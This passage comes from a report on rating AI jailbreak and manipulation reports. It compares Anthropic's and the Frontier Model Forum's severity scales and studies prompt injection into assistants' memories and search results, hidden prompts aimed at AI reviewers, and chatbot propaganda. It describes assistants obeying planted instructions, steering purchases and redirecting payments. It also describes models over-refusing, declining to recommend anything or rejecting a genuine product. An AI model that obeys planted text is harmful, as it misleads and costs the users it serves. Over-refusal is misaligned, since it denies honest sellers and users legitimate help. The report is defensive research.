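Anthropic applies the same comparison when it decides what Fable 5 should refuse. It aims to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. If many models can already find a flaw, Anthropic thinks letting Fable find it too is beneficial, because defenders use such searches to fix their own software. Unlike counting forbidden answers, rating jailbreaks by what the attacker gains takes some account of how safeguards hinder honest users.

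### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework also covers cyberattacks. Kumari reports that the Forum will take comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

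Reviewers score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four factors. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Reviewers then add severity and likelihood to get a rating from low to critical. The Forum combines the two later than Anthropic does, and a reader who has the four scores can still see which of the two produced a high rating.

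Zero gain means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. Tom's Hardware illustrates this with an attack that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so a jailbroken model that can launch one adds nothing unless its attack is better than what the attacker could buy. The Forum says the company should handle reports of zero-gain jailbreaks through its ordinary policies and security ratings, and stresses that these jailbreaks can still be harmful.

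The Forum treats gain as the most important of the four, and Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. A limit of this kind is needed because simply adding the scores can rank a jailbreak that gives an attacker little above one that gives far more. If one jailbreak scores 1 for gain and 3 on everything else, and another scores 3 for gain and 1 on everything else, the first gets 10 out of 12 and the second gets 6. A ceiling set by gain would limit the first jailbreak's score, which Anthropic's draft cannot do.

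### Where the two scales differ

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero gain | Scoring ends at CJS-0 | Ordinary policies and security ratings apply |
| Highest gain | Expert-level output or a large saving for experts, with severe consequences | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Lowest breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted |
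| Highest breadth or scope | Generalises across many targets and tasks | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Easiest to use | The model does most of the work and the user needs little skill with it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Hardest to obtain | Months of specialist work, or kept secret by a trusted reporter | Very costly computing, privileged access or special infrastructure |
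| Adjustment | Judgement may raise the level but not lower it | Gain limits the effect of the other scores |

The largest difference is in what earns the top score for gain. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum compares it with what the same model produces with its safeguards off, so a jailbreak scores 3 if it unlocks everything the model can do. The two tests give similar results for a very capable model but can differ for a middling one. A complete jailbreak of a model slightly better than public tools would unlock everything that model can do, yet the attacker would gain only a little. The sensible reading is that the model must first be much better than existing tools, and it would help if the Forum made this explicit before settling the final version.

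The scales also treat secrecy differently. Anthropic gives a discoverability score of 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, while the Forum's score depends on the money, access and equipment needed to find it. The Forum's rule is safer, since an attacker can find the same technique independently. Anthropic's rule has the advantage that the score rises as soon as someone posts the technique online.

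Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum, though it could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the new framework. Because the documents may not be independent, their agreement on four factors is weak evidence that these are the right four. Resilient Cyber argues for a fifth consideration, the system the model runs in, but the model's developer often cannot know where customers have installed it. The developer can rate the technique, and each customer then has to add what the model can reach in its own systems.

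### How to measure capability gain

The easiest way to test what a jailbreak gives an attacker is to try the same task with other tools. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic did this with the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension, and found that several less capable models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. This is good evidence that the demonstration gave an attacker little that other tools couldn't, though Anthropic had a lot to gain from that result.

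A second test examines how good the jailbroken answers are. Forcing a model past its safeguards can damage its work, and in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured the damage. Nobody can easily mark the answers to truly dangerous questions, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the original models, counting only the questions they answered:

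Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%. The researchers tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and found consistent losses. On mathematics, every jailbreak got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. In the worst case, the attacker gets a model that answers but is nearly always wrong, and a test that checked only for refusals would have counted this as a complete success.

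These models date from early 2025 or before, and current models may not lose as much accuracy. The Forum's top score for gain would serve no purpose if every jailbreak greatly reduced accuracy. Reviewers can still use the method by running a reported jailbreak on harmless problems of similar difficulty and deducting any loss of accuracy before scoring the gain.

Both of these tests examine the model's output, but the gain that matters is in what people can then do. A randomised trial measures this most directly. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, either with help from language models or with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the full sequence, against 6.6% of those without, which is four or five people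 in each group.

People with AI help did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of those without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial gives reason not to infer practical gain from a model's impressive written answers, but it doesn't show that the gain is zero. It also tested access to models in general rather than the effect of a jailbreak, and the models are now more than a year old.

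No company can run a trial for each report it receives, so reviewers will often rely on experts' estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a structured way of collecting them. Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how far AI would change the factors in one type of attack, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated again. The researchers also had language models produce estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. Even after the discussion, the specialists differed greatly in how confident they were, so a reviewer choosing alone between a gain of 2 and a gain of 3 should record the reason.

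Anthropic's own evidence suggests that help for beginners deserves more weight than its ratings give it. Anthropic reserves its highest score for help that experts would value, reasonably, because such help makes the most dangerous attacks possible. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, and Anthropic concluded that AI now does work inside a compromised network for people who could not do it themselves. Beginners far outnumber experts, so a modest gain for each beginner can add up to more harm overall.

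The study does not measure gain directly, because it has no comparison group of attackers working without AI. It also covers only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity Anthropic could see in detail. Still, a reviewer who scores a jailbreak low because it helps only novices should record that reason, so that whoever prioritizes repairs can consider the number of novices.

### The moving baseline

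Gain depends on the attacker's alternatives, so it shrinks as they improve. The most worrying objection to both scales is that if all models become more dangerous together, no single jailbreak will show much gain, and the ratings will fall while the harm grows.

Events in 2026 show how quickly this could happen. In the spring, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools by itself from start to finish, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported similarly strong abilities in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anybody can download and run. In simulated tests, its safeguards failed against simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers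 work for Anthropic, a competitor, and their findings on the safeguards need outside confirmation. Their findings on the model's abilities already have some, because a US government centre assessed it separately and also rated its cyber capabilities highly.

In the spring, a jailbreak that unlocked this kind of help would have received the top score for gain. By October, a reviewer could argue for a much lower score, since the attacker could download GLM-5.3 instead. The resulting attack would harm a hospital just as much as before, and more people would be able to carry it out.

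The lower score is still correct for deciding what to repair first, because fixing the jailbreak would no longer deprive a capable attacker of much and the engineers' time would do more good elsewhere. But scores can fall over a year without the danger falling, so the objection limits what people should use the ratings for, though it does not invalidate them. Companies also need to track what their models can do in absolute terms. The thresholds discussed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suit that purpose better, since they concern the capabilities of a whole model rather than the effect of one technique.

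Deciding which alternatives count is harder. FAR.AI tested four leading models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in the other two. If a jailbroken competitor counts as an available tool, one company's weak safeguards lower the ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks. Two companies with equally weak safeguards could each rate their own jailbreaks zero by citing the other's model. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which leaves unclear whether jailbroken competitors count.

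A workable rule would be to count open-weight models as already available to the attacker, since nobody can recall them once they have been copied, and to leave out hosted models that give the help only when jailbroken, since their owners could still fix them. Jailbreaks would score higher under this rule than under a strict comparison with everything an attacker can reach today. That seems acceptable, because it would stop companies from using one another's vulnerable models as an excuse.

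### Harms other than cyberattacks

Both scales cover cyberattacks, and each relies on a feature of that field that may be missing in others. Log4Shell's score falls to zero because scanners find the flaw and owners can then repair their software. In biology, a jailbreak's score may fall because dangerous knowledge about a disease has become easier to find. That fall is alarming, unlike Log4Shell's, because more people can get the knowledge and nobody has become immune to the disease.

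Ease of weaponization also means something different in biology. A model that can run programs may carry out an entire cyberattack, so the attacker mainly needs skill with the model. A biological attack requires laboratory work, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that practical skill remains a serious obstacle even with a model's help. A biology scale would need a separate axis for this skill, or would have to include it in gain by judging what a person could actually make.

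Breadth matters less in biology, because an attacker who wants to cause an epidemic needs only one method that works. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues more generally that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous. A scale that simply adds breadth to gain will underrate a narrow jailbreak that yields one catastrophic answer. Anthropic's discretion to raise a jailbreak's level because of a single severe output would help, and any biology version of the scale should keep it.

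Fraud is hard to rate for the opposite reason. Almost anyone can write one convincing scam letter, so a jailbroken model that writes one offers no gain. A model that writes 100,000, each fitted to its recipient, and then answers the replies can do great harm using only the skills of a competent scammer. Reviewers can account for this when rating gain if they measure cost and volume as well as difficulty. Anthropic's test, as described by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, allows this because it also counts a large reduction in the time or resources an attack requires. Anthropic's cyber classifiers currently don't cover fraud without malware.

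Gain over other tools is a good measure for harms that depend on scarce knowledge or labour, because there the alternatives determine how much difference the jailbreak makes. It is a poor measure for abuse, where the output itself injures someone. A jailbreak might make a model produce sexual images of a real person, or encourage a suicidal user to attempt suicide. If other tools could do the same, both would score zero on a gain scale, but the person in the images would be just as humiliated. For such harms, the reviewer needs a scale based on the injury and on who suffers it.

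### Cases C and D on the two scales

Case C, the universal jailbreak that unlocks expert help with cyberattacks, scores high on the two axes that describe what the attacker receives. On the Forum's framework, it would get 3 for gain if the jailbroken model attacks as well as an unguarded one, and 3 for scope because help across the whole domain must include at least two unrelated kinds of attack. Severity would then be 6 out of 6, regardless of who could find or use the technique. The likelihood scores for those two factors decide whether the total is 6 or 12.

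On Anthropic's scale, the published example closest to Case C is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which Mitchell reports as CJS-4. Case C reaches that level if the technique is public and easy to use. If a specialist needed months to find it and it takes constant skilled steering to use, the total starts lower, and the reviewer should check whether any of the grounds for raising it applies. One ground is that no fix is expected, which may well be true of a universal jailbreak.

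Case D, the offensive or freely available text, scores zero for capability gain on both scales. Mitchell's comparable example, rated CJS-0, is a well-known database attack as explained in common tutorials. Under the Forum's framework, the report would go to whoever enforces the company's content policies. Before closing it, the reviewer checks whether the text targets a real person, which would put it on a scale for abuse, and whether the technique that produced it has been tried on anything harder. If it hasn't, the report may be case C with a mild demonstration.

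## Rating the manipulation of recommendations

The scales for jailbreaks measure what a model's user gains. They don't fit case A, where a company plants "recommend us" in the memory of people's assistants, because the user gains nothing and is harmed. Microsoft's security table has no grade for the attack either, so the reviewer has to estimate the harm directly.

The harm is hard to rate because it is usually small for each person and spread over many. If a planted preference leads 100,000 people to pay $5 too much for a subscription, they lose $500,000 in total, but none of them loses enough to complain. Most won't know they have lost anything, because the answer looked ordinary and they never saw the one they would otherwise have received. The harm also depends on the subject. A biased answer about heart medicine or pensions could damage someone's health or savings, which is far more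 serious than being given a mediocre pancake recipe.

### What to estimate

It helps to split the total into five quantities, since different people hold the evidence for each.

| Quantity | What to estimate | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | How many people's assistants read or stored the planted text | The provider's logs, counts of clicks |
| Share of answers changed | How often a relevant answer differs from the one the assistant would otherwise have given | The same questions asked with and without the planted text |
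| Share acted on | How often the user follows a changed answer | Purchase records, surveys |
| Loss per decision | How much worse off the user is than with the honest answer | Prices, product tests, expert judgement |
| Duration | How many relevant questions each person asks before the influence ends | Age of stored notes, dates of repairs |

Multiplying them gives the total:

Total loss = people exposed × relevant questions per person while the influence lasts × share of answers changed × share acted on × loss per decision

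If a manipulated recommendation promotes a product that is as good and as cheap as the one the assistant would have named, the buyer loses nothing, though a competitor loses a sale. The reviewer should record competitors' losses separately, because that money has mostly moved from one business to another.

Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the five estimates could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the total could be about 12 times too high or too low. That is accurate enough to tell a trivial case from a serious one, but not to rank two similar cases. The reviewer should also note the largest plausible loss to an individual beside the total, because the total doesn't show whether one person was ruined while thousands lost pennies.

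### From fake reviewers to AI assistants

People manipulated recommendations long before they manipulated language models. Since the 1990s, shops and film sites have used recommender systems, programs that suggest items to a user based on what people with similar tastes liked. A seller can exploit such a system by registering fake users who praise its product, an attack researchers call shilling.

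Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, measured how fake users affect recommendations, using about a million ratings from the film site MovieLens. They added between 25 and 100 fake users, who gave top marks to 22 chosen films, to 7,463 real ones. They counted how many of those films appeared among each user's top 40 recommendations, because a typical search ended within the first 40. With one common algorithm, the strongest attack raised the average from 0.57 films to about 11.5 (a 1,918% increase), although the fake users made up little more than 1% of the total. With a different algorithm, the same attack raised the average only from 0.24 to about 0.5.

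The average gap between predicted and actual ratings, the usual measure of accuracy, grew by at most 0.023 on a five-point scale, even when the promoted films filled more than a quarter of the average list. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to an attack's effect, and a reviewer should test questions whose answers might include the promoted product.

Lam and Riedl also cite an experiment in which users shifted their own ratings towards manipulated predictions, which means that real users can reinforce an attack started with fake profiles.

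Attackers now have more ways to manipulate recommendations. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that alter product descriptions, which newer systems rely on heavily, and attacks that use AI to run fake users who browse and rate as people do. *The Like Trap* (2026) traces attacks on AI agents back to shilling and uses a platform's own recommendations to spread the poisoning more widely. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an assistant that summarises customer reviews, where instructions planted in a review could promote one product or discredit others. A single review might be enough if the assistant obeys the planted text, whereas shilling needed dozens of accounts to shift an average rating.

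### What Microsoft counted

The best evidence that businesses manipulate assistants' memories outside the laboratory is a study Microsoft published in February 2026. Its security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic. They found that 31 companies in 14 industries had used about 50 different prompts to try to plant a lasting preference for themselves.

The companies typically hid the prompts behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one produced the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. With the most aggressive prompts, companies tried to store whole passages of sales copy in the assistant's memory. One prompt promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site's, and another came from a security company.

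Every case involved a real business, partly because the researchers collected promotional prompts, so the cases don't show that criminals avoid the technique. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names two of the ready-made tools, both marketed as a way to get websites cited in AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, how many recommendations changed or what anybody lost. The fifty prompts could have reached very few people or millions. The count of companies is probably too low, since buttons on web pages don't have to pass through e-mail. Some attempts must also have failed, because Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant. The OECD's monitor nevertheless filed the case as an incident, reasoning that harm had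 occurred because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts, although attempts alone don't prove harm.

The study therefore provides none of the five quantities, but it does point to a side effect that a reviewer could easily miss. Many of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that trusts a site may also trust the comments strangers post there.

### Steering AI search towards a product

Researchers can measure the share of answers that planted text changes by asking the same question with and without it. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) did this in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* with Bing Copilot and Perplexity, two commercial services that search the web and write an answer. They built 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories, and in some of them planted text aimed at the language model.

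When two comparable invented cameras competed, Bing Copilot recommended the one with planted text 2.5 times as often as its rival. Without the attack it had always recommended both, so the attack's only effect was to make it recommend the rival less often. When invented cameras competed with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the attack raised the recommendation rate for the invented cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

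These figures apply only when the assistant has read the planted page. The researchers put the dummy pages on their own site and told the services to search it, since an ordinary search would not have found them. A real seller would first have to get a page into the search results. That may be easier than it sounds, because in half of the searches the researchers examined separately, Bing Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth place.

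Planted text could also promote something on a different page. This worked at most 25% of the time on Bing Copilot, but in 80% of the successful cases the answer did not mention the page that contained the planted text. A company that benefits could then plausibly deny involvement.

### The sellers' dilemma

Nestaas and colleagues next had four sellers' listings compete for a recommendation and varied how many carried planted text. An honest seller could win more recommendations by planting text too, however many rivals were already doing so. But when all four did, the services recommended every product less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything.

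This is a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had held back. It helps explain why respectable businesses might take part, which is relevant to rating the attacker's incentive.

Severity also depends on how many sellers attack. The tenth seller to attack may gain almost nothing and change few purchases, so a reviewer looking at that seller alone would find little harm. But together, the ten have left users with an assistant that recommends badly or not at all. If many sellers use the same technique, the reviewer should rate the practice as a whole as well as the individual report.

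Honest methods also work less well as more sellers use them, and they have less effect to begin with. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of rewriting web text to appeal to AI search, such as adding statistics or a more authoritative tone, on more than 1,900 queries. Most hardly changed how early the assistant cited the text, which depended far more on the page's position in the search results. The gains shrank as more sellers adopted the methods.

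This result makes a company's claim to have "optimised" its pages for AI weak evidence that any answers changed. It doesn't contradict the camera experiment, because Puerto and colleagues left out planted instructions and other deceptive methods. Optimisation may become more effective as the tools improve. In *E-GEO* (2025), an automatic optimiser easily outperformed fifteen hand-written methods of rewriting product listings.

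### Newer search and shopping assistants

Many models now resist planted instructions well but still accept planted evidence. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The study replaced some of the search results with pages promoting a chosen brand, then checked whether the model recommended that brand. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for five of the models, and the average for all 13.

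| Model | All attacks | Hidden instructions | One page posing as an authority | Several sites that seem to agree | Sites that cite a false authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 2.3 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
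| Average of 13 | 13.4 | 0.3 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |

The success of an attack depended more on the model than on the subject of the question. Cheaper models often did worse than more expensive models from the same family. For example, 12.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, and none succeeded against Sonnet. People who use free or cheap services may therefore suffer more of the harm, and a reviewer who tests only a company's best model will underestimate that harm.

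Counting recommendations also misses some influence. Among the failed attacks that used a false authority and sites citing it, 15.0% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim. However, another language model, which saw only the question and the answer, rated the answers from successful attacks as less credible, at an average of 0.39 out of 1 compared with 0.79 for failed attacks, so a careful reader might sense that something was wrong.

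In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at a later stage, when the assistant already has a shortlist and one seller has rewritten its product page. They built 600 shopping cases and promoted products that were not the best choice for the user. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a promoted product reached the top three in 4.6% of cases when the seller's text was truthful and in 72.6% when it was manipulated. The largest rise on any model was 83.2 percentage points. DeepSeek's first choice broke a requirement the user had set in 73.4% of manipulated cases, up from 23.0%, which suggests that many buyers would have suffered a real loss.

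Chen and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model and found a success rate of only 20.1%. Their average includes kinds of attack that almost never worked, and they counted only outright recommendations as successes, whereas Wen and colleagues counted any place in the top three. A reviewer can therefore learn little from a success rate without knowing how success was defined and at what stage the attack began.

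Defences reduce the problem but don't remove it. The best defence Wen and colleagues tried made the model check the evidence for and against important claims before ranking the products. It cut the promoted products' rate on one model from 78.3% to 39.1%, still far above the 8.1% with truthful text.

These experiments measure only the AI's answer, so the share of recommendations that users act on remains largely a guess. Shopping agents remove most of that uncertainty because they both choose and buy on a user's behalf. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had another AI make small edits to one product's description. A single round of edits raised the product's share of purchases by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the model, but the gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

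Planted instructions can have a much larger effect. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), they often redirected all payments to the manipulative sellers when the buyers ran on GPT-4o or either of two smaller models. In *AgentLAB* (2026), manipulated agents chose items that cost two to three times as much. In one example, the agent picked an item at $49.99 when the cheapest cost $13.71, a loss of about $36 if the two were equally good.

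Some recommendations lead directly to a security problem. Chen and colleagues asked models to suggest add-ons that would let an AI agent handle jobs such as payroll or trading. Under attack, GPT-5.4-mini accepted an invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases. A user who installed such an add-on could be giving a stranger's software access to their accounts, so the reviewer should rate such a report on a security scale. Models can also be too suspicious. With no attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine agent product in 8 of 10 cases, which would harm an honest seller.

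### Hidden prompts in papers and propaganda for chatbots

People also manipulate AI systems for reasons other than sales, and the loss is then hard to express in money. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. The papers had not yet been peer reviewed. A co-author of one paper defended the practice as a counter to lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. That defence would be stronger if the hidden text had only exposed such reviewers, for example by making the AI use an odd phrase, instead of asking for praise that benefits the author.

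Such a case exposes few people, because a paper usually has only a handful of reviewers, but one changed review could decide whether a journal or conference accepts the paper. This harms researchers whose paper would otherwise have taken the place, and later readers who rely on weaker research. Like Microsoft's study, the newspaper's count covers attempts, not changed reviews.

Propaganda aimed at chatbots could reach far more people. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes huge numbers of articles that few people read. Researchers suspect it writes them for AI systems to absorb. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about 33% of answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only 5% of answers in their test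 repeated disinformation. They thought the cause was usually a shortage of reliable material on the question, not successful manipulation.

The two studies tested different chatbots with different questions, so both figures could be right. The useful figure for a rating is the share of answers that are false when each question is weighted by how often people ask it. Questions about an obscure false claim may often get false answers but affect almost nobody, because few people ask them.

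Even that figure is hard to obtain for matters of opinion. Chen and colleagues point out that manipulation is harder to check on such questions because they have no correct answer to compare with. A reviewer can still estimate how many people received a slanted answer and describe in words the possible harm, such as a false belief about how to vote. Estimating that harm in money would suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

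### Is this ordinary marketing?

A company that planted a recommendation could defend it as marketing, since businesses have long tried to rank higher in search results and called themselves the best. Nestaas and colleagues take part of this argument seriously, and they could not say exactly where acceptable optimisation ends. Matching a page's wording to what people search for is considered good practice in traditional search optimisation, and it also makes language models more likely to recommend the page.

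The planted preference is concealed and persistent, and the user never agreed to it. An advertisement, by contrast, is usually recognizable, and it stops when the reader closes the page. In case A, someone asks for a summary and unknowingly gives the assistant a standing instruction. Microsoft compares this to adware, software that installs itself without clear consent and keeps displaying advertisements.

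Sellers also seem to gain a commercial advantage by concealing their advertising. Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored. Open advertising in chatbots is still possible. The Decoder contrasts the hidden buttons with OpenAI's advertising programme, for which the company promised to keep advertisements separate from answers.

The reply is convincing for case A but much weaker when applied to a truthful product page that anyone can read, even if the seller wrote it mainly to please an AI. Visible but exaggerated claims fall between the two, and judging them requires checking whether they are true. Providers can influence what sellers do. In *E-GEO*, a simple instruction to flag questionable content put overt manipulation at a disadvantage, and the optimised listings tended towards plainer, non-manipulative prose.

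Bad conduct doesn't always cause great harm, though. A hidden recommendation may not harm the user at all if the product is excellent, while people can be ruined by a worthless investment that was advertised openly. The reviewer should account for persistence when rating duration and for concealment when rating detection. Raising the severity as well because the method was sneaky would count the same facts twice.

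### Placing case A

The experiments tested planted web pages and product text, not notes in an assistant's memory, so their success rates are only a rough guide to case A. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people's assistants store a planted note and each person asks two relevant questions before the note disappears. If the note changes 15% of the answers and people act on 20% of those, it affects 600 decisions.

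| Subject | Assumed loss per decision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | $1 | $600 |
| Invoicing tool | $100 | $60,000 |
| Investment | $5,000 | $3 million |

If these totals could be 12 times too high or too low, the investment loss is between $250,000 and $36 million, and the recipe loss is at most $7,200. The two ranges don't overlap, so the reviewer can rank these cases despite very poor data. For a medicine, 600 people would make a worse decision about treatment, and the reviewer should describe the possible injuries instead of putting a dollar value on them.

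The grade should therefore depend on the subject of the planted note. A note that promotes a recipe site deserves a low grade, even if many people have it. One that steers medical or investment decisions deserves a high grade, because a single victim could suffer serious harm. If a company needs one grade for everything Microsoft found, a moderate grade is defensible if the reviewer marks it as uncertain. Health and finance businesses were among those involved, but nobody has shown that a planted note changed anyone's decision.

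The assistant's provider is in the best position to improve the estimate. It could search stored memories for the planted wording to count the people affected, and ask the assistant the same questions with and without the note. Those measurements would replace two of the guesses, leaving the share of recommendations that people act on as the main unknown.

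## Judging who gains from an attack and how much

To judge how likely an attack is, the reviewer has to consider the attacker's incentives, because the harm an attack does is a poor guide to whether anyone will attempt it. A planted recommendation that costs each user a few dollars may still be worth planting, while an attack that could kill people may bring the attacker nothing.

### Calculating what an attack is worth

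The expected value of an attack is the average result of making the same attempt many times:

Expected value = chance of success × gain − cost − chance of getting caught × penalty

Cost includes the attacker's time as well as money. The penalty covers fines, prison and lost business, measured as the sum the attacker would pay to avoid them. Two invented examples show how the calculation works.

A seller puts a link on its website that carries an instruction for visitors' AI assistants, and 10,000 people click it. The instruction works on 5% of their assistants, and 2% of those 500 people buy something as a result. The seller makes $50 on each of the ten sales, or $500 in total. The tool for making the link cost $50, and hardly anyone faces a penalty for using it.

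An extortionist has a 10% chance of getting $100,000 out of a company. The attempt costs $5,000 and carries a 5% chance of arrest, which the extortionist would pay $1 million to avoid.

| | Seller | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $500 | $10,000 |
| Cost | $50 | $5,000 |
| Expected penalty | About $0 | $50,000 |
| Expected value | $450 | −$45,000 |

The seller profits because the attack costs little and carries no real penalty. If better defences cut the share of notes that work from 5% to 0.5%, the seller would break even. A 10% chance of a $5,000 fine would do more, turning the profit into a loss of $50.

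For the extortionist, the penalty outweighs everything else. Without it, the attempt would earn $5,000 on average, but a chance of arrest above 0.5% turns that into an expected loss. Two people with the same tools and the same target can therefore have opposite incentives if only one of them lives within reach of the police. Even if an AI model did all the work for free, that person would still expect to lose $40,000, while the other's expected profit would double to $10,000.

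The attacker's gain is also different from the victim's loss. A vandal gains far less than the victim loses, while someone who secretly uses another person's computer to send spam may gain far more than the owner loses. In case A, the seller's $50 margin doesn't show whether the buyer got a bad product. The reviewer should keep the loss in the severity estimate and estimate the gain separately.

Incentive, like capability gain, depends on the attacker's alternatives, so an attack with a positive expected value may still go unused. Someone who could earn $4,000 from ordinary fraud has little reason to spend the same effort on an attack worth $450.

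### Why so many usable flaws go unused

Most people ignore most of the security advice they receive, yet few are harmed as a result in any given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why. It cites estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year, although about 20% use a pet's name or a significant date as a password. If attackers always found and used a person's weakest point, people with such passwords would have their accounts hijacked regularly.

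They answer that somebody who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average, counting the failures. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that finding out the name costs $1 per person and gives access to a $200 account for one person in a thousand. The attacker would spend $1 per person to earn an average of 20 cents, so although there are many profitable victims, finding them costs more than their accounts are worth.

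Florêncio and Herley take the expected gain from everyone attacked, reduce it by the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, and subtract the attacker's cost. By this formula, which has no term for punishment, many flaws would go unused even if no attacker feared arrest. Attackers also compete, so one who breaks into an easy target's account may find that others have already emptied it.

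A later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016), breaks the attacker's work into choosing a target, getting in and turning the access into money. Researchers have concentrated on getting in, but the other two steps can be harder. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everybody else. For comparison, Herley's figures for mammograms imply that a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among those without.

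Turning access into money is hard because banks can reverse most transfers. A thief with a stolen password needs a helper to receive the money and forward it irreversibly, and each helper is useful only once or twice. The supply of helpers therefore limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. Spam also pays badly. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned $2.7 million from it.

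Herley concludes that defenders can't ignore attacks that take little extra effort for each additional victim. They might be able to neglect attacks that take work for each victim, particularly if good victims are rare, hard to recognise or hard to profit from. Case A clearly needs a defence, because one button works on every visitor to a website. Case B is mixed, because sending the crafted e-mail to thousands of offices takes little effort, but somebody then has to go through the stolen files and work out which are worth money.

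Records of real attacks fit this account. *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* (Allodi, 2015) studied 75.7 million attacks that the security company Symantec recorded between 2009 and 2012, which used 374 different software flaws. Fewer than 10% of the flaws accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. Attackers had used all 374 at least once, so the imbalance exists even among flaws they thought worth trying. A natural economic explanation is that building a working attack costs about the same whether its maker uses it once or a million times. But the software's popularity could also explain part of the pattern, and the records contain only attacks that Symantec's sensors could recognise.

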